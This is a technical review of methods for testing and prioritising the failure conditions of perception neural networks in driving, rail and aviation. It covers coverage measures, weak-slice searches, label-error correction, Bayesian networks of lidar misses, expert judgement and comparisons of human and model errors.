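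Sahu and Carlan trained a network to mark the track in images taken from trains and trams, and tested it on 1,000 images from the public collection RailSem19. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added synthetic fog to all the test images, the mean intersection over union, a measure of segmentation quality, fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent.

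Adding the missing label would have lowered the coverage figure only slightly. For example, a data set with 20 yes-or-no labels might cover all 760 pairs of label values. A new label for fog adds 80 pairs, 40 of which are missing if no image contains fog. Coverage falls to 95 per cent, which still looks high even though the data set contains no fog.

A second experiment used a network that recognises stop signs. Its false-negative rate was 3.33 per cent on the original images and 32.6 per cent with synthetic snow, another condition missing from the labels. Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects images that produce unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. The false-negative rate was still 7.9 per cent on the snowy images it accepted, and a vehicle would need another way to handle the images it rejected.

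These paired tests show that the networks are sensitive to the changes, which is a good reason to collect real images of fog and snow, but they do not measure the failure rate in real weather. Random noise cut the railway network's score from 57.89 to 4.83 per cent, far more than fog did, so the network may be sensitive to many kinds of pixel change. A tester could check this by adding an equally strong change that looks nothing like fog. Sahu and Carlan used synthetic images because collecting real ones took too many resources, and they leave open whether synthetic data are an adequate substitute.

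Cody and colleagues also found that their result depended on which factors they listed. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its region on a map in which another network had grouped similar images. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49 per cent of images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred among the upright digits, but only 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair. Coverage therefore helped to predict errors, contrary to critics who had denied any connection. But when the group left out the fourth factor, the only one that changed much with rotation, the correlation disappeared.

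### Smaller domains and fewer combinations

If an ODD is too large to cover, a team can begin with a small part of it. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) divides the ODD into micro-domains, each small enough to test systematically. Its example is a locomotive in a simulation of a shunting yard in Munich. Schäfer and Cichon restricted the example to one journey between two tracks, in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and divided the route into four sections. They placed cubes on or beside the track instead of listing possible obstacles such as people and animals. The cubes had edges of up to 3 metres, in steps of half a metre.

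In the 56 simulated runs, the system detected small cubes but missed the largest ones, which were about as big as a freight wagon. Few experts would have ranked this weakness first. The authors attribute it to the settings of the algorithm that groups lidar points into objects. That algorithm does not use machine learning, so the result is only weak evidence about how neural networks fail, but it shows the benefit of testing a whole range of sizes instead of only those that seem difficult. The runs also showed that a coarse digital map made the locomotive stop for obstacles on a neighbouring track.

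Schäfer and Cichon gave priority to easy conditions as a low-risk starting point, which suits a system still in early development. A team that wanted to find the most dangerous failures first would start with different micro-domains.

Another option is to remove combinations that do not need testing. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for aviation in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Engineers first merge related dimensions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining dimensions depend on one another, and remove combinations that are impossible or not critical to safety. Next they divide each dimension into intervals, using finer intervals where differences affect safety more. Finally, they list every combination that no test has covered and create tests for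 those.

The group tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are numbers such as relative altitude, not camera images, but the combinations multiply in the same way. Five variables gave 55,296,000 combinations. This fell to 192,000 when the group treated two of the variables, the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, as having one value each.

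Physics supplied the next reduction. Two aircraft count as being in conflict if they come within 100 feet vertically, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. The largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict after τ seconds is therefore

h = 100 + 53.3 · τ feet, up to the system's limit of 1,500 feet.

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet, so a difference of 1,000 feet needs no test. After also removing cases in which the aircraft were moving apart, the group had 76,416 combinations.

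Existing simulation data covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 left after removals (2.62 per cent). The percentage fell because most of the covered combinations were among those removed. Even so, the number of combinations left to cover fell from about 185,500 to about 74,400.

Stefani and colleagues say that the constraints preserve every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on their assumptions, including the formula's assumption that the other aircraft flies level. If it can climb or descend just as fast, the limit at 10 seconds rises to about 1,167 feet, and the combination at 1,000 feet has to go back on the list. The step most like prioritising also remains untested, because the group assumed every part of each variable's range was equally critical and used equal intervals throughout.

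### The choices that remain

A team can cover combinations of values instead of ranking dimensions when it has a reasonably complete list of dimensions but little idea which ones matter. Someone still has to write that list and divide each dimension into values.

When labelled data is limited, testing more combinations also means measuring each one less precisely. With 4,000 labelled pedestrians, the Bosch team could have used about 190 in each of its 21 pairwise tests. If a detector missed none of the 190, the team could be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate in that situation was below about 1.6 per cent. The 73 tests for triples would have had only about 55 pedestrians each, raising that limit to about 5 per cent. To choose between these plans, the team would have to judge whether dangerous failures are likely to need three conditions at once.

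If the team cannot run the whole set, it also has to decide which tests to run first. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes ordered test sequences as a common solution in software testing. Some coverage measures already include priorities. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving, combines pairwise coverage with an average of single-dimension coverage, using weights that someone has to set for each dimension.

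Covering combinations evenly also conflicts with representative testing, because an icy night gets as many tests as a dry afternoon. EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires test data to be both complete and representative. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the literature does not yet offer a comprehensive process that achieves both.

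One workable compromise is to use some of the 4,000 pedestrians for coverage and hold back the rest. Fifty pedestrians in each of the 21 tests would use 1,050. That would almost certainly reveal a situation where the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians, but a situation with a 5 per cent miss rate would still have about a 1-in-13 chance of producing no misses. The team could then use the other 2,950 pedestrians where the first results look worst.

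## Starting from the model's measured errors

A team that runs its remaining tests where the first results look worst is using the model's measured errors to set priorities. It could also have chosen its first tests this way. Incident records, hazard lists and expert rankings are used to predict where a particular model will fail, but a team can measure those failures by running the model on labelled images. Developers usually have such images already, and a single run gives a result for every condition that the labels record.

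The team can also repeat the measurement after every round of training. In the WildDash study, extra training moved dirty windscreens from third to first among the hazards, which nobody could have known without measuring again. Measurement can also reveal weaknesses that few people would suspect. For example, the simulated locomotive detected small obstacles but missed the largest ones.

### Ryan and McDermid's argument

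Ryan and McDermid give a deeper reason for starting with the model. Engineers can design an ordinary component for a certain temperature range and fit a sensor that shows when the temperature leaves it. A human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did, and can notice when conditions are no longer suitable. Neither safeguard works for a neural network, because its input is arrays of numbers rather than concepts such as rain or road. The inputs it handles well may not match any conditions that people can name. The paper gives the example of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. The usual dimensions, such as weather and road type, would not distinguish that wall from any other.

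Testers who work only from a human description could cover every condition on their list and still not know where the network fails. Ryan and McDermid call this false confidence, and warn against assuming that fog or rain must be hard for a network because it is hard for people.

One proposal is for engineers to use the human description to design the system, then "interrogate" the trained network to find out where it actually works. For each gap between the two, they would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if the gap was dangerous enough and no other remedy worked better, because retraining can change where the network works and force them to revise the safety analysis.

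Ryan and McDermid are "unsure how feasible" this is, and their position paper reports no experiment. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use, which they consider a substantial challenge. That translation would also bring human categories back in. The street art is a single example of a mismatch, so it can't show how often mismatches matter. Human categories also have some predictive value, since most of the hazards that experts listed for WildDash were associated with worse results.

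### Searching for weak slices

Engineers can examine a model's errors by looking for weak slices, which are subsets of the data where its error rate is well above average. The members of a weak slice also have to share something that a tester can recognise. Grouping all the missed pedestrians together, for example, would give an error rate of 100 per cent but would not help explain the errors.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from dimensions that a safety expert might include in an ODD. They use SliceLine, an algorithm that searches tables of data. It scores every single value, then every pair of values from different dimensions. With the settings they chose, the score is

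score = 0.95 · (e_S − e) ÷ e − 0.05 · (N − n) ÷ n,

where e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall error rate, n is the number of objects in the slice and N is the total number. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. For the invented detector from the first section, which missed 4 per cent of 1,000 pedestrians, the scores are:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score |
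|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 20 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Night | 120 | 14.2% | 2.0 |
| Rain | 200 | 9.5% | 1.1 |

The search ranks rainy nights first, although the separate results for rain and for night barely showed the problem. It ignores slices with less than 1 per cent of the data, so it would have left out rainy nights if the data had contained only nine pedestrians in those conditions.

A search over many slices will also find some that look weak by chance. Nine yes-or-no dimensions give 18 single values and 144 pairs, or 162 slices. If each slice held 20 pedestrians and the true miss rate were 4 per cent everywhere, about one slice, on average, would still show a miss rate of 20 per cent or more. A team should therefore check a weak slice on new pedestrians before spending much of its budget there.

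### Labelling the images automatically

The search needs to know the conditions for every object, but public driving data sets rarely record details such as clothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues fill in the missing details with CLIP, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) that scores how well a phrase fits an image. Their procedure for street scenes has five steps:

1. Cut each pedestrian out of the image and discard the very small ones.
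2. Let CLIP choose a value for age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur.
3. Add what the data set already records, such as whether something partly hides the pedestrian.
4. Record whether the model under test found that pedestrian.
5. Run the search, once with the measured error rates and once with rates corrected for wrong labels, and merge the two lists.

The group discards small pedestrians because neither CLIP nor a person can label them reliably and the effect of size would dominate the results. It also argues that small pedestrians matter less for safety because they are often far away. This is doubtful at higher speeds, because a car travelling at 100 km/h needs roughly 80 metres to react and stop, so it has to detect people who are still small in the image.

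### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothing and 5 per cent of the others. CLIP labels some pedestrians as wearing dark clothing, but only 70 per cent of them are. The measured error rate for this group is

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 5% = 22.5%.

Wrong labels have made the weakness look milder than it is. To recover the true rate, a tester also needs the results for pedestrians labelled as not wearing dark clothing. If 95 per cent of those labels are right, the measured error rate in that group is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. Let a and b be the two measured rates (22.5 and 6.25 per cent), and let p and q be the shares of correct labels in the two groups (0.70 and 0.95). Then

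true rate = (a · q − b · (1 − p)) ÷ (p + q − 1),

which gives (22.5% × 0.95 − 6.25% × 0.30) ÷ 0.65 = 30%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate p and q by checking 60 images by hand for each label value. An estimate of 70 per cent from 60 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which would move the corrected rate in this example between about 28 and 32 per cent. The correction becomes unreliable when p + q is close to 1, because the two labelled groups then contain nearly the same mix of pedestrians and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The method is meant to discard such slices.

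The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's, although a dark, blurred figure could cause errors in both. The group found that the assumption does not always hold and derived extra terms to account for the dependence, but left them out of the search because estimating them would take too much manual checking.

### Results on portraits and street scenes

The group first tried the method on 200,000 artificial records with known weaknesses. When the labels were good, the search found the same weak slices as with perfect labels. When many labels were wrong, the uncorrected search found only a few of these slices, while the merged list recovered most of them along with some false ones. The labelling errors in these records were random, so the experiment did not test the doubtful assumption.

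A second trial used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits with human labels for details such as hats and beards. The model under test was a general image classifier that recognised a person in 94.4 per cent of the portraits. All seven of the top slices in the merged list involved hats. The classifier often called such pictures an "artifact", probably because it focused on the hat. Three of the slices show how the correction performed:

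| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's labels | After correction | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The uncorrected rate was too low in all seven slices, by an average of about 16 percentage points. The corrected rate was too high in six of them, and its average error was about 10 points. The ranking was more accurate than the rates, because the seven slices included the six worst according to the human labels. Without the correction, hats combined with pale skin wrongly ranked first because CLIP is poor at judging pale skin.

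The group then tested three models on street and railway scenes. The table shows the slice with the highest error rate among each model's top five:

| Data set | Slice | Corrected error rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Partly hidden, not blurred | 22% | 6% |
| Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 10% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 | Young, dark skin | 100% | 64% |

These results can suggest which conditions to test, but the rates are unreliable. All five top slices for BDD100K include the label "not blurred", which was right for only 48 per cent of the pedestrians who received it. The label "blurred" was right for 71 per cent, so p + q − 1 is only 0.19. The correction therefore multiplies the measured difference between the two groups, and any error in it, by about five. The finding about partly hidden pedestrians is more credible because the data set itself records occlusion.

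The RailSem19 slice contains 173 pedestrians. The published difference from the average is 46 percentage points, which implies that the formula gave an impossible 110 per cent and that the result was then capped at 100.

All five Cityscapes slices involve dark skin, but only 55 per cent of the pedestrians labelled as dark-skinned had been labelled correctly. A lower detection rate for people with dark skin would be a serious fault, so the measurement is worth repeating with human labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues also note that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, so a tester would need to compare people in similar light to separate the effect of skin colour from that of poor contrast.

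### Clustering errors without named dimensions

A search over named dimensions can find only weaknesses that involve those dimensions. Clustering methods avoid this limit. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. An algorithm then finds groups of images that have similar embeddings and on which the model makes many errors. Nobody has to decide beforehand what the images in a group might have in common.

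However, someone has to work out what a cluster means. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that methods such as Spotlight identify groups with many errors but do not explain the causes, which limits their use for repairing a model. Domino, another method, describes the groups by finding text that fits the images.

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the portraits. Spotlight's top cluster had an error rate of 92 per cent but no description. Domino put 64 per cent of all the classifier's errors into one cluster and produced descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person", which would not help a developer decide which images to collect. The third method, SVM-FD, described its cluster as people wearing hats but did not identify the combinations with the highest error rates. None of the three top clusters overlapped much with the five worst of the named slices. However, this comparison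 favours named dimensions, because a cluster that revealed a real weakness outside the list would also have overlapped little with those slices.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can interpret clusters correctly. They showed 15 participants 40 clusters of images on which an object detector had done badly. The clusters came from Domino and PlaneSpot, a method introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). For comparison, participants also saw random selections of the detector's errors. For each set of images, participants described where they thought the detector underperformed, for example on a certain object in a certain setting. The researchers then collected up to 40 new images that matched each of the 180 descriptions and measured the detector's accuracy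 on them.

Participants were right more often with the clusters than with the random errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. For instance, the images might all show snow even though the detector works well in snow and fails for another reason. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same cluster. A company that acted on a wrong interpretation could spend a winter collecting snow images without fixing the detector, so it should first test the interpretation on new images, as the researchers did.

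Another approach is to propose explanations first and then check them against the errors. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model list conditions that might cause trouble, such as a bicycle at night or one lying on the ground, and took further conditions from automatic descriptions of the images. A second model scored how well each object matched each condition, and they kept a condition only if the error rate rose with the score. They rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and the check was inconclusive for cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few examples.

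To evaluate the method, three experienced researchers examined the errors of several models and defined 21 weak slices for object detection. For each slice, the measure was the share of the ten best-matching objects that really belonged to it:

| Source of candidate conditions | Share that belonged |
|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 0.62 |
| Patterns in the images only | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.73 |

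General knowledge contributed more than the images did, which seems to count against starting from the data. But methods could get credit only for finding weaknesses that the three researchers had named, not unforeseen ones, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' other errors with correct answers. A clustering method scored 0.28 on the same test, perhaps partly because the adapted version treated a whole image as wrong if it contained a single error.

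One weak slice the method identified was bicycles partly hidden by a person. Further training that gave more weight to such images raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training on bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

### Filling gaps with synthetic images

If the data contain too few examples of a condition, developers can try to generate more. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) used combinatorial testing to choose text prompts for an image generator and found new systematic errors in existing classifiers. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Bosch and the University of Kassel, builds on this work. It proposes a loop in which engineers generate test images for combinations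 of ODD conditions, test the model on them, add synthetic training images where it does badly, and retrain it. The loop would cover larger groups of dimensions only for safety-critical combinations.

The proposal separates a data gap, where there is too little evidence to judge the model, from a confirmed performance gap, where the evidence shows that the model falls short. Suppose a detector may miss at most 10 per cent of pedestrians on rainy nights, and a team tests it on 20 of them. If the detector misses two, the measured miss rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent, so the team has a data gap and needs to test on more pedestrians. If the detector misses ten, the true rate is almost certainly above 30 per cent, so the performance gap is confirmed and the team can start repairing the detector.

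Moustafa and colleagues also distinguish ways training data can fall short. A data set might have no images of rainy nights, rainy-night images with hardly any pedestrians, or rainy-night images with many pedestrians who all appear in the same street. Counting rainy-night images would detect only the first problem.

The paper describes a concept and reports no experiment. One weakness is that the same process generates both the test images and the new training images. A detector could learn to handle the generator's version of fog and pass the next synthetic test without improving in real fog. Moustafa and colleagues recognise that synthetic and real images differ and recommend training on both. The final test should use real images too.

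### Conditions missing from the data

No search or clustering method can find errors in a condition that the data do not contain. The weather labels on the railway images that Sahu and Carlan used did not include fog, so a search over those labels could not have found the weakness that synthetic fog exposed.

Conditions that are present in the data but rare cause nearly the same problem. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) describes a small trial at the car-software company CARIAD with 1,000 frames of urban driving. Hüger asked a language model for conditions that might make pedestrians hard to detect, then chose six that software could tag automatically and gave each a weight. The 200 frames with the highest total weights formed the test set. Only two of the 1,000 frames showed night scenes and three showed glare. Both night frames entered the test set, but two frames are too few to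 estimate a miss rate. No glare frames entered it. Hüger had given glare a low weight partly because it was rare in the data, so its rarity helped keep it out of the test.

In the trial, 98.5 per cent of the selected frames contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34 per cent of a random sample. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because only frames with a risk tag could count. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames had one, so a random sample could be expected to reach at most about 37 per cent. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected frames (87.3 per cent) than in the random ones (95.5 per cent), probably because several tags relied on the detector's own output. If it detected nobody in a frame, the software could not tag the frame as containing a small or partly hidden pedestrian, so the frame was less likely to be selected. Developers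 who use a model's output to choose its tests can therefore overlook the scenes where it fails completely.

Hüger's remedy for sparse evidence is to publish every result with a list of the conditions that the data barely cover. The list stops readers from mistaking an absence of recorded errors for good performance, although it doesn't show how the model performs in those conditions.

Collecting more data at random fills such gaps slowly. If a condition affects one pedestrian in 10,000, a random sample of 4,000 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. Finding 300 affected pedestrians would take a sample of about three million. Searching for the condition deliberately usually takes less effort, but someone has to specify the condition first.

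The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that developers collect an initial data set and study how it varies, from the raw signals up to the meaning of the scene. They can start with classical tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, though the largest variations may not be the ones that cause errors. The report says this bottom-up work "must be combined with top-down analysis" of the operating domain, and acknowledges that new conditions are hard to anticipate.

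To follow this advice, a team can rank the conditions for which it has enough data by measured error, and use incident records and experts to propose the rest. It can also write the experts' beliefs into a causal model and revise it as results arrive. The team might use some of the 2,950 pedestrians left over after the coverage tests to confirm the weakest slices, and reserve several hundred for conditions such as fog and glare, where the perception model has no recorded errors because nobody has tested it there.

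## Do experts' first choices agree with the data?

Researchers from Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern built a causal model of this kind for a lidar system. Two experts chose the conditions and the links between them, and the probabilities came from recorded drives. The researchers then showed the experts scenes that the model explained badly, and the experts proposed changes.

### A Bayesian network for missed objects

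*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes the first version. A test car carried four lidars on its roof, and a neural network detector turned their measurements into a list of objects. An object counted as missed if it appeared in the reference labels but the detector reported nothing at its position.

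The experts expected the detector to miss more objects when they were blocked by something in front of them (occlusion) or partly outside the sensor's view (truncation). They also expected weather to affect the light and the state of the road, both of these to affect reflections, and reflections to affect misses. These expectations were not entirely independent of the data, because they came partly from what the experts had seen while the team was collecting it.

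A Bayesian network represents such beliefs as a diagram. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects without ever forming a loop. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of a complete description of one object:

Pr(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π Pr(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ).

In the experts' diagram, the direct causes of a miss are occlusion, truncation and reflection. The diagram greatly reduces the data needed because there are fewer probabilities to estimate. If each of the seven variables had two values, the diagram would need only 19 numbers, compared with 127 for giving every combination its own probability. However, each missing arrow represents an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another, which may be wrong.

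The researchers filled in the tables by counting. If the recordings contained 200 largely hidden objects with no truncation and no reflection, and the detector missed 60 of them, the table would give a miss probability of 30 per cent for that combination.

The first results supported the experts' view of occlusion, since the detector missed largely hidden objects more often than fully visible ones. The evidence for the network as a whole was less clear. Given a single condition such as weather, it predicted misses with 72 to 76 per cent accuracy, but a rule that always predicts the more common outcome might be just as accurate.

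### How the test finds unexplained scenes

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested whether the experts had left something out. For misses, the test works as follows:

1. Split the recordings at random, using 80 per cent to learn the tables and 20 per cent for the test.
2. For each test object, look up the learned probability of what happened to it (detected or missed), given its occlusion, truncation and reflection.
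3. Calculate the share of training objects whose outcomes had an equal or lower probability. This share is the object's p-value.
4. Count the object as surprising if its p-value is below 5 per cent.
5. Flag the scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects are surprising.

Suppose the detector misses a fully visible car, an outcome with a learned probability of 2 per cent. Of 999 training objects, 30 had less probable outcomes and nine had equally probable ones. The method adds the test object itself to the count and uses a range because of the ties, so the p-value lies between 30/1,000 and 40/1,000. The whole range is below the 5 per cent limit, so the car counts as one surprising object. If the range were 4 to 8 per cent, a quarter of it would be below the limit and the car would count as 0.25. A scene with 20 objects needs a total above 1 to be unusual enough for the experts to examine.

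Even a perfect network would leave some scenes unexplained, because rare outcomes happen. The experts could therefore attribute a scene to chance if they saw nothing in it that was missing from the network.

On average, the test flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes. This made the experts' work manageable, but the figure may also be low because the training and test data were similar. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that such data are often highly correlated. The test might have flagged more scenes in recordings from new roads.

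The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for misses. They attributed 29 to chance and saw at least one possible new condition in the other 33, often more than one. They named traffic density and vehicle size in 20 scenes each, vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) in 11, and road context (motorway or urban) in 7. In 8 scenes they suspected errors in the reference labels, which are a measurement problem rather than a weakness of the detector.

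### What changed when the experts revised the network

The researchers added some of these conditions to the network, learned the tables again and counted the unexplained scenes. They also tried removing truncation. A lower count means that the revised network explains more scenes:

| Change to the network | Change in unexplained scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
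| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Road context affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation does not affect misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The experts' first network therefore lacked a condition that seems to matter. It also included truncation, which made almost no difference in these recordings. In the earlier paper, the experts had already asked for more data on truncation.

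Traffic density appears to affect both occlusion and misses, which makes it a confounder. Vehicles hide one another in dense traffic, so if dense traffic also causes misses for other reasons, hidden objects will look harder to detect than they are. To measure the effect of occlusion, testers should compare hidden and visible objects at the same traffic density.

The 29 per cent increase for vehicle activity is weaker evidence than it looks. Vehicle activity has four values, so adding it as a direct cause quadruples the number of rows in the table for misses and leaves fewer objects in each. This makes the probabilities less reliable, which could create surprises even if activity does affect misses. Traffic density also has four values and the same drawback, so the large decrease it produced is more convincing.

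The result for road context is weak evidence about cities, because the recordings contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Elsewhere, the paper gives the size of the data set as about twenty thousand instances and does not explain the difference. The researchers did not test vehicle size, which the experts had named as often as traffic density.

The experts also judged their own revisions. They had no fixed threshold for accepting a change and could draw on their experience. Adee and colleagues regard this as an advantage over purely automatic methods, but it makes the verdicts less independent. The researchers tested traffic density on the same recordings in which the experts had noticed it, and new drives would have been a stricter test. With only two experts and one detector, the study usefully demonstrates how to correct an expert's model.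 It can't establish how often experts are right, because nobody asked the two to rank their conditions before the test.

### Overconfidence and incomplete lists

There is far more evidence on experts' accuracy in other fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) analysed 530 experts' assessments of 580 quantities from their own fields. The organisers could check every answer against a true value.

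Cooke and his co-authors found that combining experts' full ranges into one distribution and taking its middle gave better single estimates than averaging the experts' middle values. A team that only wants a ranking therefore still has a reason to ask for ranges. In the first round of the invented fog panel, the test driver expected 60 missed pedestrians per 1,000 (range 20 to 150) and the data engineer expected 250 (range 100 to 400). Averaging the middle values gives 155. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between the stated values, the middle of the combined distribution is about 131, because the test driver's narrower range has more influence.

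A narrow range can also be a sign of overconfidence, and then it has too much influence. Weighting experts by their past performance can reduce this problem if some experts are consistently better than others. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), a working paper on 49 studies, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi call the opposite view the "Random Expert Hypothesis", the idea that differences in performance are due to chance and do not persist. In the 2021 analysis, performance weights gave better point estimates than equal weights. This is evidence against the hypothesis and weakens Hanea and Nane's case for using equal weights for best estimates. It is not known how well perception engineers would score on such questions.

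Experts can also be too confident that their list is complete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to judge a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. They varied the diagram, for instance by leaving out whole branches, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing.

*Fault Trees* also reports that people considered a branch more important when it was divided in two. The same could happen on a test plan, where a panel that rates "weather" as one item might give it less total weight than a panel that rates rain, fog and snow separately. A facilitator can check for this by having two groups of experts rate the same conditions, divided differently for each group.

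An "everything else" category does not fully make up for conditions missing from a list. Suppose a panel would attribute 30 per cent of misses to fog and 10 per cent to unlisted conditions. If the organisers delete fog from the list, the share for unlisted conditions should rise to 40 per cent. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that this share rises by less than it should when items are removed. A team should therefore reserve more tests for unlisted conditions than the panel's estimate suggests.

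### Vivid failures and shared experience

The 1994 experiment is also relevant to the concern that experts give too much weight to recent or dramatic failures. It separated several possible explanations for the underestimates and identified reliance on ease of recall, which Soares and colleagues described as a broad threat to judgements of likelihood. It is uncertain how strongly this affects perception engineers, since the experiment concerned fault trees, not sensors.

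A related risk in the lidar study is that the things experts named in flagged scenes may be just as common in ordinary ones. Vehicle activity stood out to them in 11 flagged scenes, yet adding it made the network worse. To judge whether something is unusual about flagged scenes, experts also need to see ordinary ones. If traffic is dense in 20 of 33 flagged scenes and in 20 of 33 ordinary ones, it doesn't explain why scenes were flagged. A team could mix the two kinds and hide from the experts which scenes the test had flagged.

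Adding more experts helps less if they all have similar experience. Suppose all experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of n experts is then as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten experts are worth only 1.8 independent experts, and no number of them is worth more than two. An optical engineer and a test driver who make different mistakes can therefore be more useful than ten optical engineers. The formula says nothing about the true value of r for perception engineers, but a team can estimate it by comparing several rounds of their predictions with test results.

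### Are models weak where people are?

Experts who have no measurements may imagine how well they could see in a condition and assume that a model would perform similarly. Ryan and McDermid warned against this assumption, and recent comparisons of people and models make it possible to check parts of it.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a striking failure of the assumption. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers because the pattern of movement is easy to recognise as a person. With the recommended crosswalk lighting of 20 lux, the cars' automatic braking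 reduced their speed by these averages:

| Car | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the dummy in reflective strips under any lighting. An engineer who ranked clothing by how visible it is to people would have tested black clothes first and reflective strips last. More light did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95 per cent for the dummy in white at 10 lux, but by only 62 per cent at 20 lux.

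These tests cover whole braking systems, so the fault could lie in the sensors, the perception software or the decision to brake. IIHS does not know why the two cars failed. The Subaru did not have this problem, which suggests that only some designs have this weakness.

Controlled experiments with images allow a more general comparison. They often measure error consistency, which tells whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than chance would predict:

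κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each classifies 80 per cent of images correctly, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they make mistakes on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance.

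Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used this measure on pictures of objects with 65 combinations of distortion (such as reduced contrast, blur or noise) and strength. They first put these very different distortions on one scale of difficulty by measuring how much each lowered people's accuracy compared with undistorted pictures. They then left out the pictures that nobody could recognise and compared people's errors with those of several families of models.

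People's errors matched other people's more closely than they matched almost any model's. Under strong blur or noise, the overlap between people's errors and those of convolutional networks, an established type of image model, fell to nearly zero. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently similar to people, but they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

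A test plan, however, ranks conditions, not individual images. An engineer can be right that fog is harder than clear air without knowing which pedestrians the detector will miss. The experiment partly supports experts' rankings of conditions, because the models' accuracy broadly followed people's and declined as the distortions became stronger. But the models' accuracy varied more across types of distortion. A guess that dense fog is harder than thin fog is therefore safer than a guess that fog is harder than glare.

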